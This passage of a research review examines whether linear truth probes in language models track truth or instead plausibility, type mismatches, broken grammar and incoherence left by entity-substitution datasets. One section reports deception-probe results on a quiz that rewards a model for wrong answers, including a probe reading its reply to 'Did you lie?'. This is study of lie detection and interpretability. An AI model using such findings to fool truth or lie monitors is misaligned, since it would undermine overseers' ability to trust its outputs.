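A direction learned from the "likely" dataset, which includes sweater blurbs and Python questions, was better than one learned from true and false statements about cities at making the 70B model accept false translations, but much worse at making it reject true ones. Logistic regression on "likely" had little effect on the smaller model, with scores of 0.05 and 0.08. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because all these tests used plain translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95. Running the same test on negated translations would have set truth against probability.

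Their result has since led others to draw conclusions that the "likely" dataset can't support. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trains probes on it in Llama 3.1 8B and correctly describes it as a dataset about plausibility. The paper then treats better transfer to true-or-false statements as confirmation that its method captures truthful output. But a good plausibility probe would also transfer well to any dataset where the true statements are the probable ones.

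Evidence from short statements may carry over only partly to edited passages. Marks and Tegmark chose the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones, so that statements ending in "China" would not be disproportionately true. This removes most of the difference in rarity but leaves the difference in fit, as corpus substitution also tends to do. The city statements also end with the country, right before the punctuation that the probe reads, whereas a swapped name may appear well before the end of a long paragraph.

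The most important difference is that the usual substitution dataset has no counterpart to the negated statements, so the improbable version is always labeled "false". Marks and Tegmark's results show that a probe *can* find information about truth beyond probability, but not that it will do so when probability predicts its training labels just as well.

### False answers that are more likely

The strongest recent control makes the false answer more likely than the true one. In their own data, von Klinski and colleagues first found that the honest answer had the higher likelihood in 83.1% of pairs, averaged across their characters. They then built a quiz in which wrong answers earn a point and right answers earn nothing. After many rounds of mostly wrong answers, Llama 3.3 70B gave the wrong answer to the next question a higher likelihood than the right one in all 100 test pairs.

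A probe that measured only likelihood would score an AUROC of 0 on this test. Two probes trained on plain statements and their negations scored 0.982 and 1.000, and a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" scored 1.000. The other six earlier probes scored between 0.399 and 0.791, which suggests that likelihood influences their scores but doesn't fully explain them.

This supports the idea that training on negated statements keeps a probe from relying on likelihood, though the success of the "Did you lie?" probe shows that other training data can do so too. Negated statements do not guarantee protection against other cues, since both probes trained with them did far worse than chance on the square-bracket questions.

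The quiz is also easier than it looks, because each question comes with a line giving its "factual assessment", and a probe could succeed by checking whether the answer agrees with that line. The false answers are also very different from "Taiwan" in a history passage, since they are a plain "yes" or "no" that a game makes likely.

### Historical beliefs as a test of likelihood

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their truth probes may track coherence or likelihood, and one of their experiments provides some evidence on this. They trained a separate probe to distinguish falsehoods a historical character would have accepted from those the character would have rejected. This "endorsement" probe was 95.2% accurate, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only −0.003 with the truth probe's direction. A cosine of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, and two random directions in that space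 would typically be further from 0, at about ±0.023.

So the truth probe measures a different feature from what a character would endorse. It could still be tracking likelihood, because Sturgeon and colleagues did not train a likelihood probe and compare its direction with the truth probe's. Even probes with perpendicular directions can give correlated scores if the two features tend to rise together in the model's activations.

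In the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, the truth probe gave an average score of +0.41 to true statements that the characters would have accepted, −1.10 to accepted falsehoods, and −0.97 to rejected ones. Books and websites discuss the luminiferous aether at length, while people have little reason to repeat a falsehood invented for an experiment. If the probe mainly tracked how often people write such things, the accepted falsehoods should have scored higher than the rejected ones, but they scored slightly lower. However, Sturgeon and colleagues did not report the statements' probabilities, and much of what people write about the aether says that it doesn't exist.

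### Odd wording and weaker truth signals

Improbable text may also make truth itself harder to detect. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered the wording of true and false statements in ways that should not change what a probe can learn about truth. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the labels but should leave the two classes as separable as before.

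The probes were trained and tested on the altered text itself, so a drop in AUROC can't be due to moving a probe from clean text to altered text. It means the truth of the altered statements was harder to recover from the activations, at least for that kind of probe.

On the simplest dataset, all three methods they tried on Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or above, and their scores fell as average perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarized each such trend by the slope of a regression line. For their linear probe, the slopes were:

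| Model | True-False (simple facts) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | OpenBookQA (elementary science) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope with a single predictor is a correlation and can't go below −1, so it is safest to interpret only the signs and the rough differences in steepness. A flat slope doesn't necessarily mean that a probe is robust, because a probe that separates true from false poorly at the start has little accuracy to lose. For that reason, they left Llama 3.2 1B, which started at 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes.

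Perplexity is also only a partial explanation. Translation lowered AUROC sharply without raising perplexity, while negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the linear and nonlinear probes. Typos can garble the word that makes a statement true or false, which removes some of the information from the text as well as making it harder to find in the activations. Still, for typos, punctuation and Yoda's word order, larger increases in perplexity went with larger losses in AUROC.

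Suppose a swapped name has a similar effect. Only the false passages in a substitution dataset are odd, so the edit both weakens their truth signal and adds a signal of its own. In the toy model, truth and edits start out equally strong, with class averages of +1 and −1 on each coordinate. If the oddness of the edited passages moves their average on the truth coordinate from −1 to −0.4, the classes differ by 1.4 on truth and 2 on edits. Each coordinate's contribution to the gap in scores is again proportional to the square of this difference, which gives 1.96 for truth and 4 for edits. The edit's share of the gap rises from half to about two thirds, although the edit signal has not grown stronger.

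The 0.4 from this example should not be taken as an estimate. Haller and colleagues altered whole statements, whereas swapping one name in a 200-token passage would hardly change their measure of perplexity. Making the inserted name more probable, for instance by matching it to the original, should reduce both effects, but a probable name can still be the wrong kind of thing for its slot.

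## Wrong entity types and damaged grammar

A *type mismatch* occurs when the inserted entity is the wrong kind of thing for its slot, such as a date where a person belongs. Drawing the replacement from the same type as the original should prevent this, but Longpre and colleagues sort all answers into only five types. Their method can therefore replace Saint Peter with Mary Quant, a fashion designer, as the guardian of the gates of heaven, because both count as persons.

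Some of their other examples are stranger. In one passage, the United States has "1000 sq metres farmers" instead of 3.2 million. A check on types would not catch this, because an area and a head count are both numbers. In another passage, New Amsterdam replaces the Cuban Revolutionary Forces as the side that defeats the Bay of Pigs invasion, and in a third, someone graduates from Canberra instead of Louisiana State. Longpre and colleagues don't say which policy produced each example, so some may be deliberate type swaps. But the last one could easily come from a swap between entities of the same type, because "Canberra" can name a city, a government or a university, and the software has to pick one label.

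"The His Airness River" has a different cause. The correct answer to the question of what lies east of the Jordan River is the country Jordan. The software evidently linked that answer to the basketball player Michael Jordan, whose nicknames include "His Airness", and then replaced "Jordan" with the nickname wherever it appeared, including in the river's name. This made the passage meaningless, although an alias edit should keep it true.

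*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gives an idea of how often swaps go wrong. One of its authors checked 200 of them, half from Natural Questions and half from another question-answering dataset, HotpotQA, and rated 26 (13%) as broken. In one, an anatomy term had replaced a building. The two entities had the same type label, so the swap passed the automatic checks. (A finer set of types would catch some of these.)

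### Traces in the grammar

A swap can also damage the grammar around the name. A probe can't detect the damage before the token where it first appears. The examples below are invented, except for the farmers and the river.

| Trace | Example | Earliest token where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Article | "an Ohio senator" becomes "an Texas senator" | "Texas" |
| Duplicated word | "the Astros" becomes "the the United Nations" | The second "the" |
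| Capitalization | A sentence now begins "the United Nations" | The first "the" |
| Partial name | "The Jordan River" becomes "The His Airness River" | "His" |
| Number agreement | "The Beatles were" becomes "Mary Quant were" | "were" |
| Units | "3.2 million farmers" becomes "1000 sq metres farmers" | "farmers" |
| Gender agreement | "Saint Peter lost his keys" becomes "Mary Quant lost his keys" | "his" |
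| Leftover short name | "John Wayne" replaces "Saint Peter", but a later "Peter" stays | "Peter" |
| Token length | "Dajana Eitberger" takes more tokens than "Germany" | The name's second token |

Pronouns and short names that refer to the replaced entity may appear several sentences after the swap. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), which describes a dataset made by entity substitution, lists as a limitation that its software doesn't update them. A longer replacement name isn't an error like the others, but it shifts the position of every later token, and a probe could use that shift if the activations reflect position.

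A probe at the end of a text can detect damage from earlier in the text. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, fitted difference-of-means probes to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. The probes could not distinguish the two at the token before the error, but they could at the error itself and at the closing punctuation. The test used single sentences, so it doesn't show that the signal would persist through a long paragraph.

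### What human graders noticed

Longpre and colleagues graded 80 to 100 Natural Questions examples of each kind themselves. For fluency, the grader decided whether the new answer fit grammatically into its passage. For correctness, the grader highlighted the words that answered the question, and the example passed if these matched the intended answer. Correctness therefore doesn't measure whether the passage is true. The Mary Quant passage passes if the grader highlights "Mary Quant".

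The last column is calculated from the fluency figures. It gives the AUROC a classifier would have if it distinguished original from edited passages using only whether the graders found each passage fluent.

| Passages | Fluent | Correct | AUROC from fluency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 91% | |
| Popularity substitution | 98% | 87% | 0.50 |
| Alias substitution | 86% | 80% | 0.56 |
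| Corpus substitution | 84% | 82% | 0.57 |
| Type swap substitution | 16% | Not graded | 0.91 |

Alias edits lost 12 points of fluency although, barring accidents like the river, they stayed true. Corpus edits lost 14 points and became false. With samples this small, the two losses are indistinguishable, so a probe that relied on fluency would penalize true alias edits about as heavily as false corpus edits. (This is what makes alias edits useful as a control.)

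The perfect record of popularity substitution may have little to do with popularity. Longpre and colleagues restricted their popularity experiment to people. If the examples they graded also swapped only people's names, the 98% may only mean that one person's name usually fits in place of another's. Numbers and organizations come with units and articles, which may not fit after a swap.

An AUROC of 0.57 is far too low to explain a probe's near-perfect performance on corpus substitutions. But the graders only answered yes or no, and a model's activations could reflect oddities too small for a human reader to reject. The graders also seem to have judged more than grammar, since 84% of type swaps failed even though many of them, such as "guarded by the United Nations", are grammatical. The fluency ratings probably mix broken grammar with wrong types, so we can't tell from them how much each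 contributes.

### How type swaps changed the model's answers

Longpre and colleagues also tested whether their question-answering model would accept an answer of the wrong type. Let $p_o$ be the share of questions for which the model gave the original answer, and $p_s$ the share for which it gave the substitute. Their *memorization ratio* measures how often the model stuck to the original when it chose between the two:

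$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

When a name replaced a number or a date, the ratio was at least 83% on questions that resembled the training data. Longpre and colleagues describe this as the model giving the original answer at least 83% of the time, but the ratio counts only answers that match the original or the substitute. A model that gave the original answer to 50 questions out of 100, the substitute to 10 and something else to 40 would also have a ratio of 83%.

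Corpus substitution on training questions gave a ratio of only 29.5%. The comparison is rough because that figure pools all answer types, but the gap is large. As with famous and obscure substitutes, truth can't explain the gap, because the passage is false whether the number of farmers becomes 5,000 or "Mary Quant". The model was much more likely to answer from memory when the substitute was also the wrong type of answer, so it was sensitive to plausibility.

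Other results are consistent with this. The model gave the substitute more often when the original answer was a name, especially if the substitute was also a name. For each policy, Longpre and colleagues also examined 40 answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute. After type swaps, 65% of these were invented and did not appear in the passage, compared with 47.5% after corpus substitution.

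Still, an implausible substitute wasn't enough to make the model give the original answer. On development questions whose answers had not appeared in training, the ratio was low for every combination of types, perhaps because the model had not strongly memorized the original answers. The question also provides information that a bare passage doesn't. "How many farmers are in usa?" calls for a number, so the model could detect that "Mary Quant" is the wrong type of answer without evaluating the passage.

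### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

Those experiments recorded answers, while more recent work on event plausibility examines probabilities and activations. This newer work suggests that a type mismatch is one of the easiest things for a probe to detect.

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 phrases with several endings each. For example, baking a cake inside an oven is probable, inside an airfryer improbable, and inside a freezer impossible. Baking one inside a sigh, which is a type mismatch, is *inconceivable*, meaning that it would make no sense in any imaginable world.

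Fifty people rated how likely the events were on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages were 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable ones, 5.0 for impossible ones (such as baking a cake inside a freezer) and 4.2 for inconceivable ones (such as baking a cake inside a sigh). The last two were statistically indistinguishable. But in all five GPT-2 and Llama 3 models tested, average surprisal rose at each step from probable to inconceivable, then rose again for ungrammatical endings such as "baking a cake inside grasp". Rare words don't explain this, because the inconceivable endings were more common in a large text collection than the others.

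Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for these categories in the activations. They used the closing period of each sentence, much as Marks and Tegmark did for truth, and computed a difference of means for each pair of categories. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the resulting directions sorted sentences from other datasets at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better. (Each test compared two matched sentences, which is easier than judging one passage alone.)

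The inconceivable sentences separated from the rest first: in smaller models, in earlier layers and earlier in training. Improbable and impossible sentences separated from each other last. A probe trained on mismatched entities would therefore have a strong cue before the model can make subtler distinctions. A model needs no history to recognize "The United States declared war on September" as false, but it does need some for "The United States declared war on Taiwan", which describes a conceivable event.

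*In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) seems to give a different result for the early layers. The study tested Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on 1,520 sentences. Half were plausible, such as "The baker near the school bakes bread", and half ended with an implausible word, such as "sunlight". The classifier beat chance only in layers 18 to 30 of 32, with a peak AUROC of 0.723. But it received only one number per layer, the average of all the activations in the sentence. An ordinary probe weighs thousands of numbers separately, so it could well detect the mismatch in earlier layers.

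### Mismatches that probability misses

Matching the edited passages to the originals on surprisal might not remove the cue. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compares odd but possible sentences, such as one in which a car gets a parking ticket from "the explorer", with impossible sentences whose wording suits the topic, such as one in which the ticket comes from "the brake". On pairs of this kind, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

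Lepori and colleagues' directions reliably separated the sentences in the same kind of pair, where probability failed. The activations evidently carry information about type that the sentence's probability doesn't reflect. So a researcher could choose substitutes that suit the topic, match the average surprisal of the two classes, and still leave a difference that a probe can use.

The activations may encode something other than entity type, such as how concrete a sentence is. The direction from impossible to inconceivable correlated mainly with how easy a sentence is to picture and whether it brings physical objects or places to mind. That makes sense for sentences that put "a sigh" or "yesterday" where a solid object belongs. Replacing Saint Peter with "September" makes a similar change, so a probe trained on such swaps might partly measure how concrete the passage is.

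*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) shows how hard it is to say what such a signal represents. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe separated coherent statements from contradictions, paradoxes and similar puzzles with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (chance is 0.5), while classifiers that used only word patterns or length reached at most 0.54. But all the coherent statements were controls that Lee wrote to accompany the puzzles. As Lee acknowledges, coherence therefore coincides with a statement's role in the experiment, just as truth coincides with being unedited in a substitution dataset.

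A mismatch is also a matter of degree, and context can make a mismatched sentence sensible. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) had people rate how much sense 200 sentences made, all taken from datasets of implausible or nonsensical text. People rated only 45.5% as pure nonsense, and 24.5% once a language model had supplied a context. Both raters called "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" nonsensical, then found it nearly sensible after reading about lightning that made the figures in a portrait appear to run. The raters agreed only weakly, so the percentages are rough. Readers are also used to place names standing for their people, so a model may represent New Amsterdam defeating an invasion more as false history than as a category error.

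### A few broken passages can tilt a probe

It might seem that 13% of broken swaps would matter little when the other 87% are sound. With a difference of means, the size of the disturbance matters as well as the number of passages. In the toy model, keep the truth coordinate at +1 or −1, but let the second coordinate register damage, whether from a wrong type or broken grammar. It is 0 in an intact passage and −6 in a damaged one, so damage moves the activations three times as far as falsehood does. (The 6 is invented.) If 15% of the false passages are damaged and none of the true ones, the class averages are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, -0.9)$, and the probe is

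$$\theta = (2,\; 0.9)$$

An intact true passage then scores 2 on average and an intact false one −2. A true passage with grammar damaged by, for example, a clumsy alias edit scores $2 - 0.9 \times 6 = -3.4$. The probe ranks it below an intact false passage, even though 85% of the false passages in its training data were intact. With these proportions, the reversal happens whenever damage shifts the activations by more than about 5.2.

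Discarding the broken passages would solve this particular problem if someone can find them. The automatic checks passed the anatomy term, and human graders would pass "Mary Quant" because it is a person's name where one belongs and breaks no rule of grammar. The rest of the sentence reveals the substitution, since it still describes the guard as the keeper of the keys to the kingdom.

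## Inserted entities that clash with the rest of the passage

A swap changes the answer's name but leaves the passage's other details about it unchanged. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2023) gives an example in which London replaces Washington, D.C., as the capital of the USA, but the sentence lists the Washington Monument among the capital's landmarks. Given this sentence as evidence and asked for the capital, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C."

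The sentence is grammatical, and London is a common name used where a city belongs, but it looks wrong next to the monument. Someone who didn't know the capital of the USA could still suspect that London had replaced the name of another city.

### What a swap leaves behind

If a program replaces every "Abraham Lincoln" in a passage with "Millard Fillmore", an earlier US president, details that fit Lincoln but not Fillmore could remain.

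| Leftover | Text after the swap | How a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname | "Millard Fillmore, known as Honest Abe" | "Abe" is not short for "Millard" |
| Relative | "Millard Fillmore's son, Robert Todd Lincoln" | The surnames differ |
| Landmark | "the Lincoln Memorial, which honors Millard Fillmore" | The names differ |
| Date | "Millard Fillmore took office in 1861" | Fillmore left office in 1853 |
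| Identifying fact | "Millard Fillmore issued the Emancipation Proclamation" | Lincoln issued it |

Pronouns can also reveal a swap, as when "his" is left referring to Mary Quant. The nickname, the surname and the memorial would look odd to almost anyone who can read English. The date and the proclamation look odd only to a reader with some knowledge of history, which most large language models have.

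Inserted numbers can clash with the rest of a passage even when no historical facts are involved. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the entities in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones and wrote rules to keep each text consistent. If a passage reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must still add up. Dates must stay in order, a place must match the word for its inhabitants, and lifespans must be plausible. The annotation took about two hours per document, even with an AI model drafting the rules. Ordinary entity substitution replaces the answer without checking for these inconsistencies.

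### Incoherent is not the same as false

A passage is *coherent* if its parts fit together. We can see how coherence differs from truth by changing the city and the landmark separately. As before, a passage counts as true if its key claim is true, and here the key claim is about which city is the capital of the USA.

| Capital named | Coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. (true) | The Washington Monument is one of its landmarks | Big Ben is one of its landmarks |
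| London (false) | Big Ben is one of its landmarks | The Washington Monument is one of its landmarks |

The usual substitution dataset contains only the true coherent passages and the false incoherent ones. A probe that measured nothing but coherence would therefore separate its two classes, then fail on the other two kinds of passage. (The sentence with London and Big Ben is still odd, because London doesn't go with "USA", but that oddness *is* the false claim.)

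Unedited text can also look like a bad swap. Baltimore has its own Washington Monument, so a sentence listing it among the city's landmarks is true, but its names clash just as those in the London sentence do.

Incoherence also isn't just another name for the improbability of the inserted word. Let $c$ be the text before the answer, $e$ the original name, $e'$ the substitute, and $r$ the rest of the passage, which the edit leaves alone. The swap raises the passage's total surprisal by

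$$\ln \frac{p(e \mid c)}{p(e' \mid c)} \;+\; \ln \frac{p(r \mid c, e)}{p(r \mid c, e')}$$

The left term is the extra surprise at the name, and the right term is the extra surprise at everything after it. If "Washington Monument" has a probability of 0.02 after the original name and 0.0002 after "London" (both numbers are invented), the monument alone adds 4.6 to the right term. Choosing a substitute exactly as probable as the original in its slot would make the left term zero but could still leave the 4.6. This later surprise is also nearer the final token, where most probes read.

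### How Xie and colleagues made coherent conflicts

Xie and colleagues suspected that models in earlier work had kept their original answers when a passage contradicted them because edited passages are easy to recognize as fake. So they had a language model write each conflicting passage in full. They used PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata facts, and StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions take several steps of reasoning.

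1. Ask the model a question without any passage, and have it explain its answer. Asked for the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, GPT-4 named Demis Hassabis and described how he founded and led the company. Drop questions that the model can't answer.
2. Choose a rival answer. For PopQA this is another entity of the same type, such as Jeff Dean. For StrategyQA it is the opposite verdict.
3. Have ChatGPT write a short passage supporting the rival answer. The prompt allows it to make up evidence, provided the result is as realistic as possible.
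4. Run a separate classifier to check that the explanation supports the model's answer and that the new passage supports the rival. Drop the question if either fails. On 200 examples that people had labeled, this classifier was 99% accurate.
5. Give the model its own explanation as a passage and ask again. Drop the question if the answer changes, as it did for ChatGPT on 4.7% of the PopQA questions at this stage.

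For ChatGPT, 7,949 of the 14,267 PopQA questions passed these filters. ChatGPT's explanation did not support its answer for about a quarter of the questions it had answered.

Xie and colleagues also made substituted passages by replacing the answer in the model's explanation with a random entity of the same type. They then showed the model one passage and asked it to choose between its original answer, the rival answer, and "uncertain". The models still tended to give their original answer when shown substituted passages, even though they had been instructed to use the passage. They mostly switched when shown generated passages for the same questions.

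In a related test, eight models each received two passages supporting the rival answer and none supporting their own. Some of these passages came from Wikipedia instead of ChatGPT. The models' memorization ratios on PopQA ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%, so even the model with the highest ratio gave the rival answer more than five times as often as its own. In a sample of 1,000 questions where Llama 2 7B had switched to the rival answer after a single passage, it usually gave that answer a probability of at least 95%.

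One of the generated passages supports a false answer with details that fit it, which substitution can't do. Asked who composed the opera *Orlando finto pazzo*, the model correctly named Vivaldi, and its explanation mentioned the Baroque era, violin concertos and a premiere in Venice in 1714. The rival answer was Yasunori Mitsuda, who writes music for video games. Swapping the names would have put Mitsuda in Venice in 1714. ChatGPT instead invented a consistent but entirely false account, with an invitation from a director, several months of studying Italian opera, and a premiere at La Scala in 2019.

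The rival answer is sometimes true. On PopQA, ChatGPT initially answered 44.6% of questions correctly and 44.4% incorrectly, and Xie and colleagues kept both sets. When the model was wrong, they used the correct Wikidata answer as the rival. For example, the model's answer for the producer of the film *The Cardinal* was Martin Ransohoff, so the contradicting passage credits the actual producer, Otto Preminger. A passage can therefore conflict with parametric knowledge because it is true, which makes these cases useful for separating truth from conflict and, with some additions, from editing.

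### Is incoherence the reason?

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence. That is plausible, but they did not measure coherence, and the two kinds of passage differ in other ways.

The model wrote the original passages to argue for its own answer, and the details left after the swap still support that answer. The Washington Monument, for example, is decent evidence that the capital is Washington, so a model could answer "Washington D.C." by reasoning from the passage, without rejecting it as unreliable. Because the same details also make the passage incoherent, the experiment can't separate the effect of the incoherence from the effect of the evidence for the original answer.

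Generated passages also support the rival answer more directly. In one, the rival answer to the question about the capital of the Kingdom of France is Néma, a town in Mauritania. The passage calls Néma the capital in its opening sentence, cites an official website that lists it as the capital, and ends by saying there is no doubt about it. The passage isn't especially coherent, though, since a kingdom that no longer exists has no government website. The classifier also removed generated passages that did not support the rival answer, while Xie and colleagues describe no such filter for the substituted ones.

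*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) offers overlap with the question as another explanation. It compares generated passages with retrieved ones on questions where the generated passage was wrong. On one dataset, word overlap with the question averaged 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones. The models preferred the generated passages more strongly as the gap in similarity to the question grew. ChatGPT wrote Xie and colleagues' passages to support a stated claim, so they may overlap with the question more than passages made by substitution do, but nobody has reported the overlap for both kinds.

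Length is a further candidate. The longer contradicting passages that Adarsh and colleagues used came from this dataset, though their sample may not match the questions in the substitution test. Xie and colleagues also showed how much detail matters when ChatGPT sees evidence for both answers:

| Evidence for the model's answer | Evidence for the rival answer | Kept its answer | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
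| Full passage | Full passage | 42.7% | 56.7% |
| Bare answer | Full passage | 43.9% | 54.9% |
| Full passage | Bare answer | 79.9% | 18.8% |

A bare statement that London is the capital of the USA contains no leftover monument that clashes with London, yet ChatGPT seldom accepted such statements. So the absence of internal clashes isn't enough to persuade a model, at least when a full passage supports a different answer. Supporting detail evidently accounts for some of the persuasiveness that Xie and colleagues attribute to coherence.

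Better evidence for coherence comes from a test in which the text hardly changes. Tighidet and colleagues replaced a growing share of the entities in each document with invented ones and asked questions that require reasoning about the document. Accuracy fell as the share rose toward 50%, then partly recovered by the time every entity was invented. This happened in every model they tested this way, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Unfamiliar names can't be the only difficulty, because accuracy would then have kept falling as more of them appeared. Broken arithmetic can't explain the dip either, because all the versions followed the rules on sums and dates. Half-replaced documents mix familiar entities with invented facts about them, and that mixture seems to cause additional errors. However, the study measured whether models answered correctly, not whether they accept a rival answer.

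*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines a similar question about training data. Small models, with 3.5 to 86 million parameters, were trained on Wikipedia text with substituted entities, then tested on whether they favored the true paragraph in a pair. They did so in about 70% of pairs when the substitutes were random, but in only 46% to 49%, roughly chance, when the substitution was coherent. The paper explains that the 70% is hard to interpret because a model that only tracked how often names occur would favor the true paragraph in nearly every pair.

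A model's prior knowledge still affects its answers when a passage is coherent. Xie and colleagues found that models kept their original answers more often on questions about popular entities, even when a generated passage was the only evidence. Good writing also can't make some false claims plausible. In a passage claiming that snow is black, for example, ChatGPT began by explaining that ice crystals reflect every color and so look white.

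In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models keep their original answers more often when those answers are right. They gave models three passages contradicting the original answer, using ChatGPT to write the false ones. ChatGPT gave up right answers for false passages more readily than it gave up wrong answers for true ones. Its memorization ratio, which is higher when a model keeps its own answer more often, was 18.1% for right answers and 50.7% for wrong ones on Natural Questions, and 19.6% and 39.4% on TriviaQA. Most of the smaller models showed little difference or the opposite pattern.

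Jin and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. There may be more ordinary explanations. The true passages may have come from Wikipedia, which isn't written to support a particular answer as a generated passage is. ChatGPT's answers were also wordy, and only 26% of them matched the reference exactly, so some answers marked wrong may have been right but worded differently. The result does show that ChatGPT doesn't reliably detect a false passage, even when it can give the right answer without one, and that it usually repeats the passage's answer if the passage is well written.

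### Truth probes and the sentences before them

All of these experiments recorded answers, whereas Schouten and colleagues measured truth probe scores. Their results show how much a probe's score for a sentence depends on the text before it.

In one of Schouten and colleagues' datasets, the prompt describes a picture, such as four children playing in water, and marks the description as correct or incorrect. A second claim follows, for example that the children are wet. The other dataset consists of school science questions, with relevant facts as premises and a possible answer as the second claim. Schouten and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on Llama 2 7B, using text whose premises were all marked correct. The table shows the probes' average scores.

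| Dataset | Premise marked | Claim that fits the premise | Claim that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Correct | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Science questions | Incorrect | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Pictures | Correct | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Pictures | Incorrect | 0.81 | 0.19 |

In the picture examples, the model can't see the picture and the prompt presents the description as false, so there is little reason left to think that the children are wet. The probe still gives such claims 0.81. Like a coherence detector, it appears to respond mostly to whether the claim fits the earlier sentence, and much less to whether the prompt presented that sentence as true. Wording explains part of the gap, because labels in this dataset are known to be predictable from the claims' wording alone.

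Training with premises reduced the probes' sensitivity to irrelevant text but didn't eliminate it. On the science questions, random characters shifted the logistic regression score 0.52 times as far as the real premise did, down from 1.04 without such training. An unrelated premise shifted it 0.58 times as far, down from 0.90. Choosing a different layer didn't help, since Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe beat chance and was unaffected by the premises.

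They also tested cause and effect in Llama 2 13B by shifting the activations of a premise toward "false". The probe's score then fell for claims that followed from the premise and rose for claims that contradicted it, by at most about ten percentage points. A sentence that the model represents as false can therefore lower the score of a later sentence.

A probe that reads the final period of the London sentence might give a low score for several reasons. The score might reflect the false claim about the capital, or the claim about the monument, which the swap also made false because "its landmarks" now means London's. It might also reflect the poor fit between London and the monument, or just the change to the earlier text. If the passage continued with a true sentence about the US Congress, that sentence could also score lower because of the text before it. Researchers can therefore attribute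 a score at the end of an edited passage to the key claim only after ruling out the other causes.

False text also changes a model's predictions for what follows. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that models give the correct completion of a sentence a lower probability after false sentences than after true ones. Shifting activations along the truth direction tended to raise that probability again. A real passage with a single swap still contains many true statements, so those that follow the swap become somewhat less expected.

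False passages can affect activations even when they are coherent. Adarsh and colleagues compared Xie and colleagues' passages with random Wikipedia paragraphs of the same length in words. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, passages contradicting parametric knowledge rotated the difference between true and false completions 18 degrees more than the random paragraphs. Passages that agreed with parametric knowledge rotated it 7 degrees less than the random paragraphs. Length therefore can't explain the whole effect of contradiction in that model, and neither can leftovers from a swap, because Xie and colleagues' passages had none. But in Qwen3 4B, the contradicting passages rotated the difference no more than random Wikipedia text. The passages were also built around larger models' answers, so they may not always have contradicted what these smaller models had stored.

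A coherent context can even reverse a probe's scores. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B. They included "opposite day" prompts, which tell the model to give wrong answers, so that the direction would not merely follow whichever answer the prompt called for. They then replayed scripted conversations in which an AI model discusses its consciousness or the spiritual power of chakras. By the end, false answers to questions about the conversation's topic scored as more factual than true ones, while scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

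Lampinen and colleagues did not test swapped names, but their result suggests that two equally false passages could shift a probe's scores in opposite directions. A passage that builds a consistent case for a false claim might raise that claim's score, while an out-of-place "London" might lower it. Consistency alone may not be enough to raise the score, since a science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect than the conversations.

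## What probes trained on edited text have detected

Zhao and colleagues trained their probes to distinguish NQ-Swap prompts containing the original passage from those containing the swapped one. The probes read the last token before the model answers. Every prompt included three worked examples to show the model how to format its answer, and no question appeared in both the training and test data.

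In Llama 3 8B, the probes were at chance in the early layers. Accuracy began to rise around layer 8 of 32, reached about 90% at layers 13 and 14, and then fell slightly. A companion paper, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024), found the same rise toward the middle layers in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

Two later studies trained similar probes on NQ-Swap. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* reached only about 80% on Llama 3 8B, again peaking at layer 13. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reached 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, at layer 20 of 28.

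Yen also ran into a problem that can arise with any dataset of originals and edited copies. Splitting the prompts at random often put one member of a pair in the training data and the other in the test data. Accuracy at layer 8 was then 24%, far below chance, because each such test prompt closely resembled a training prompt with the opposite label. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 56%.

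### What the layers suggest

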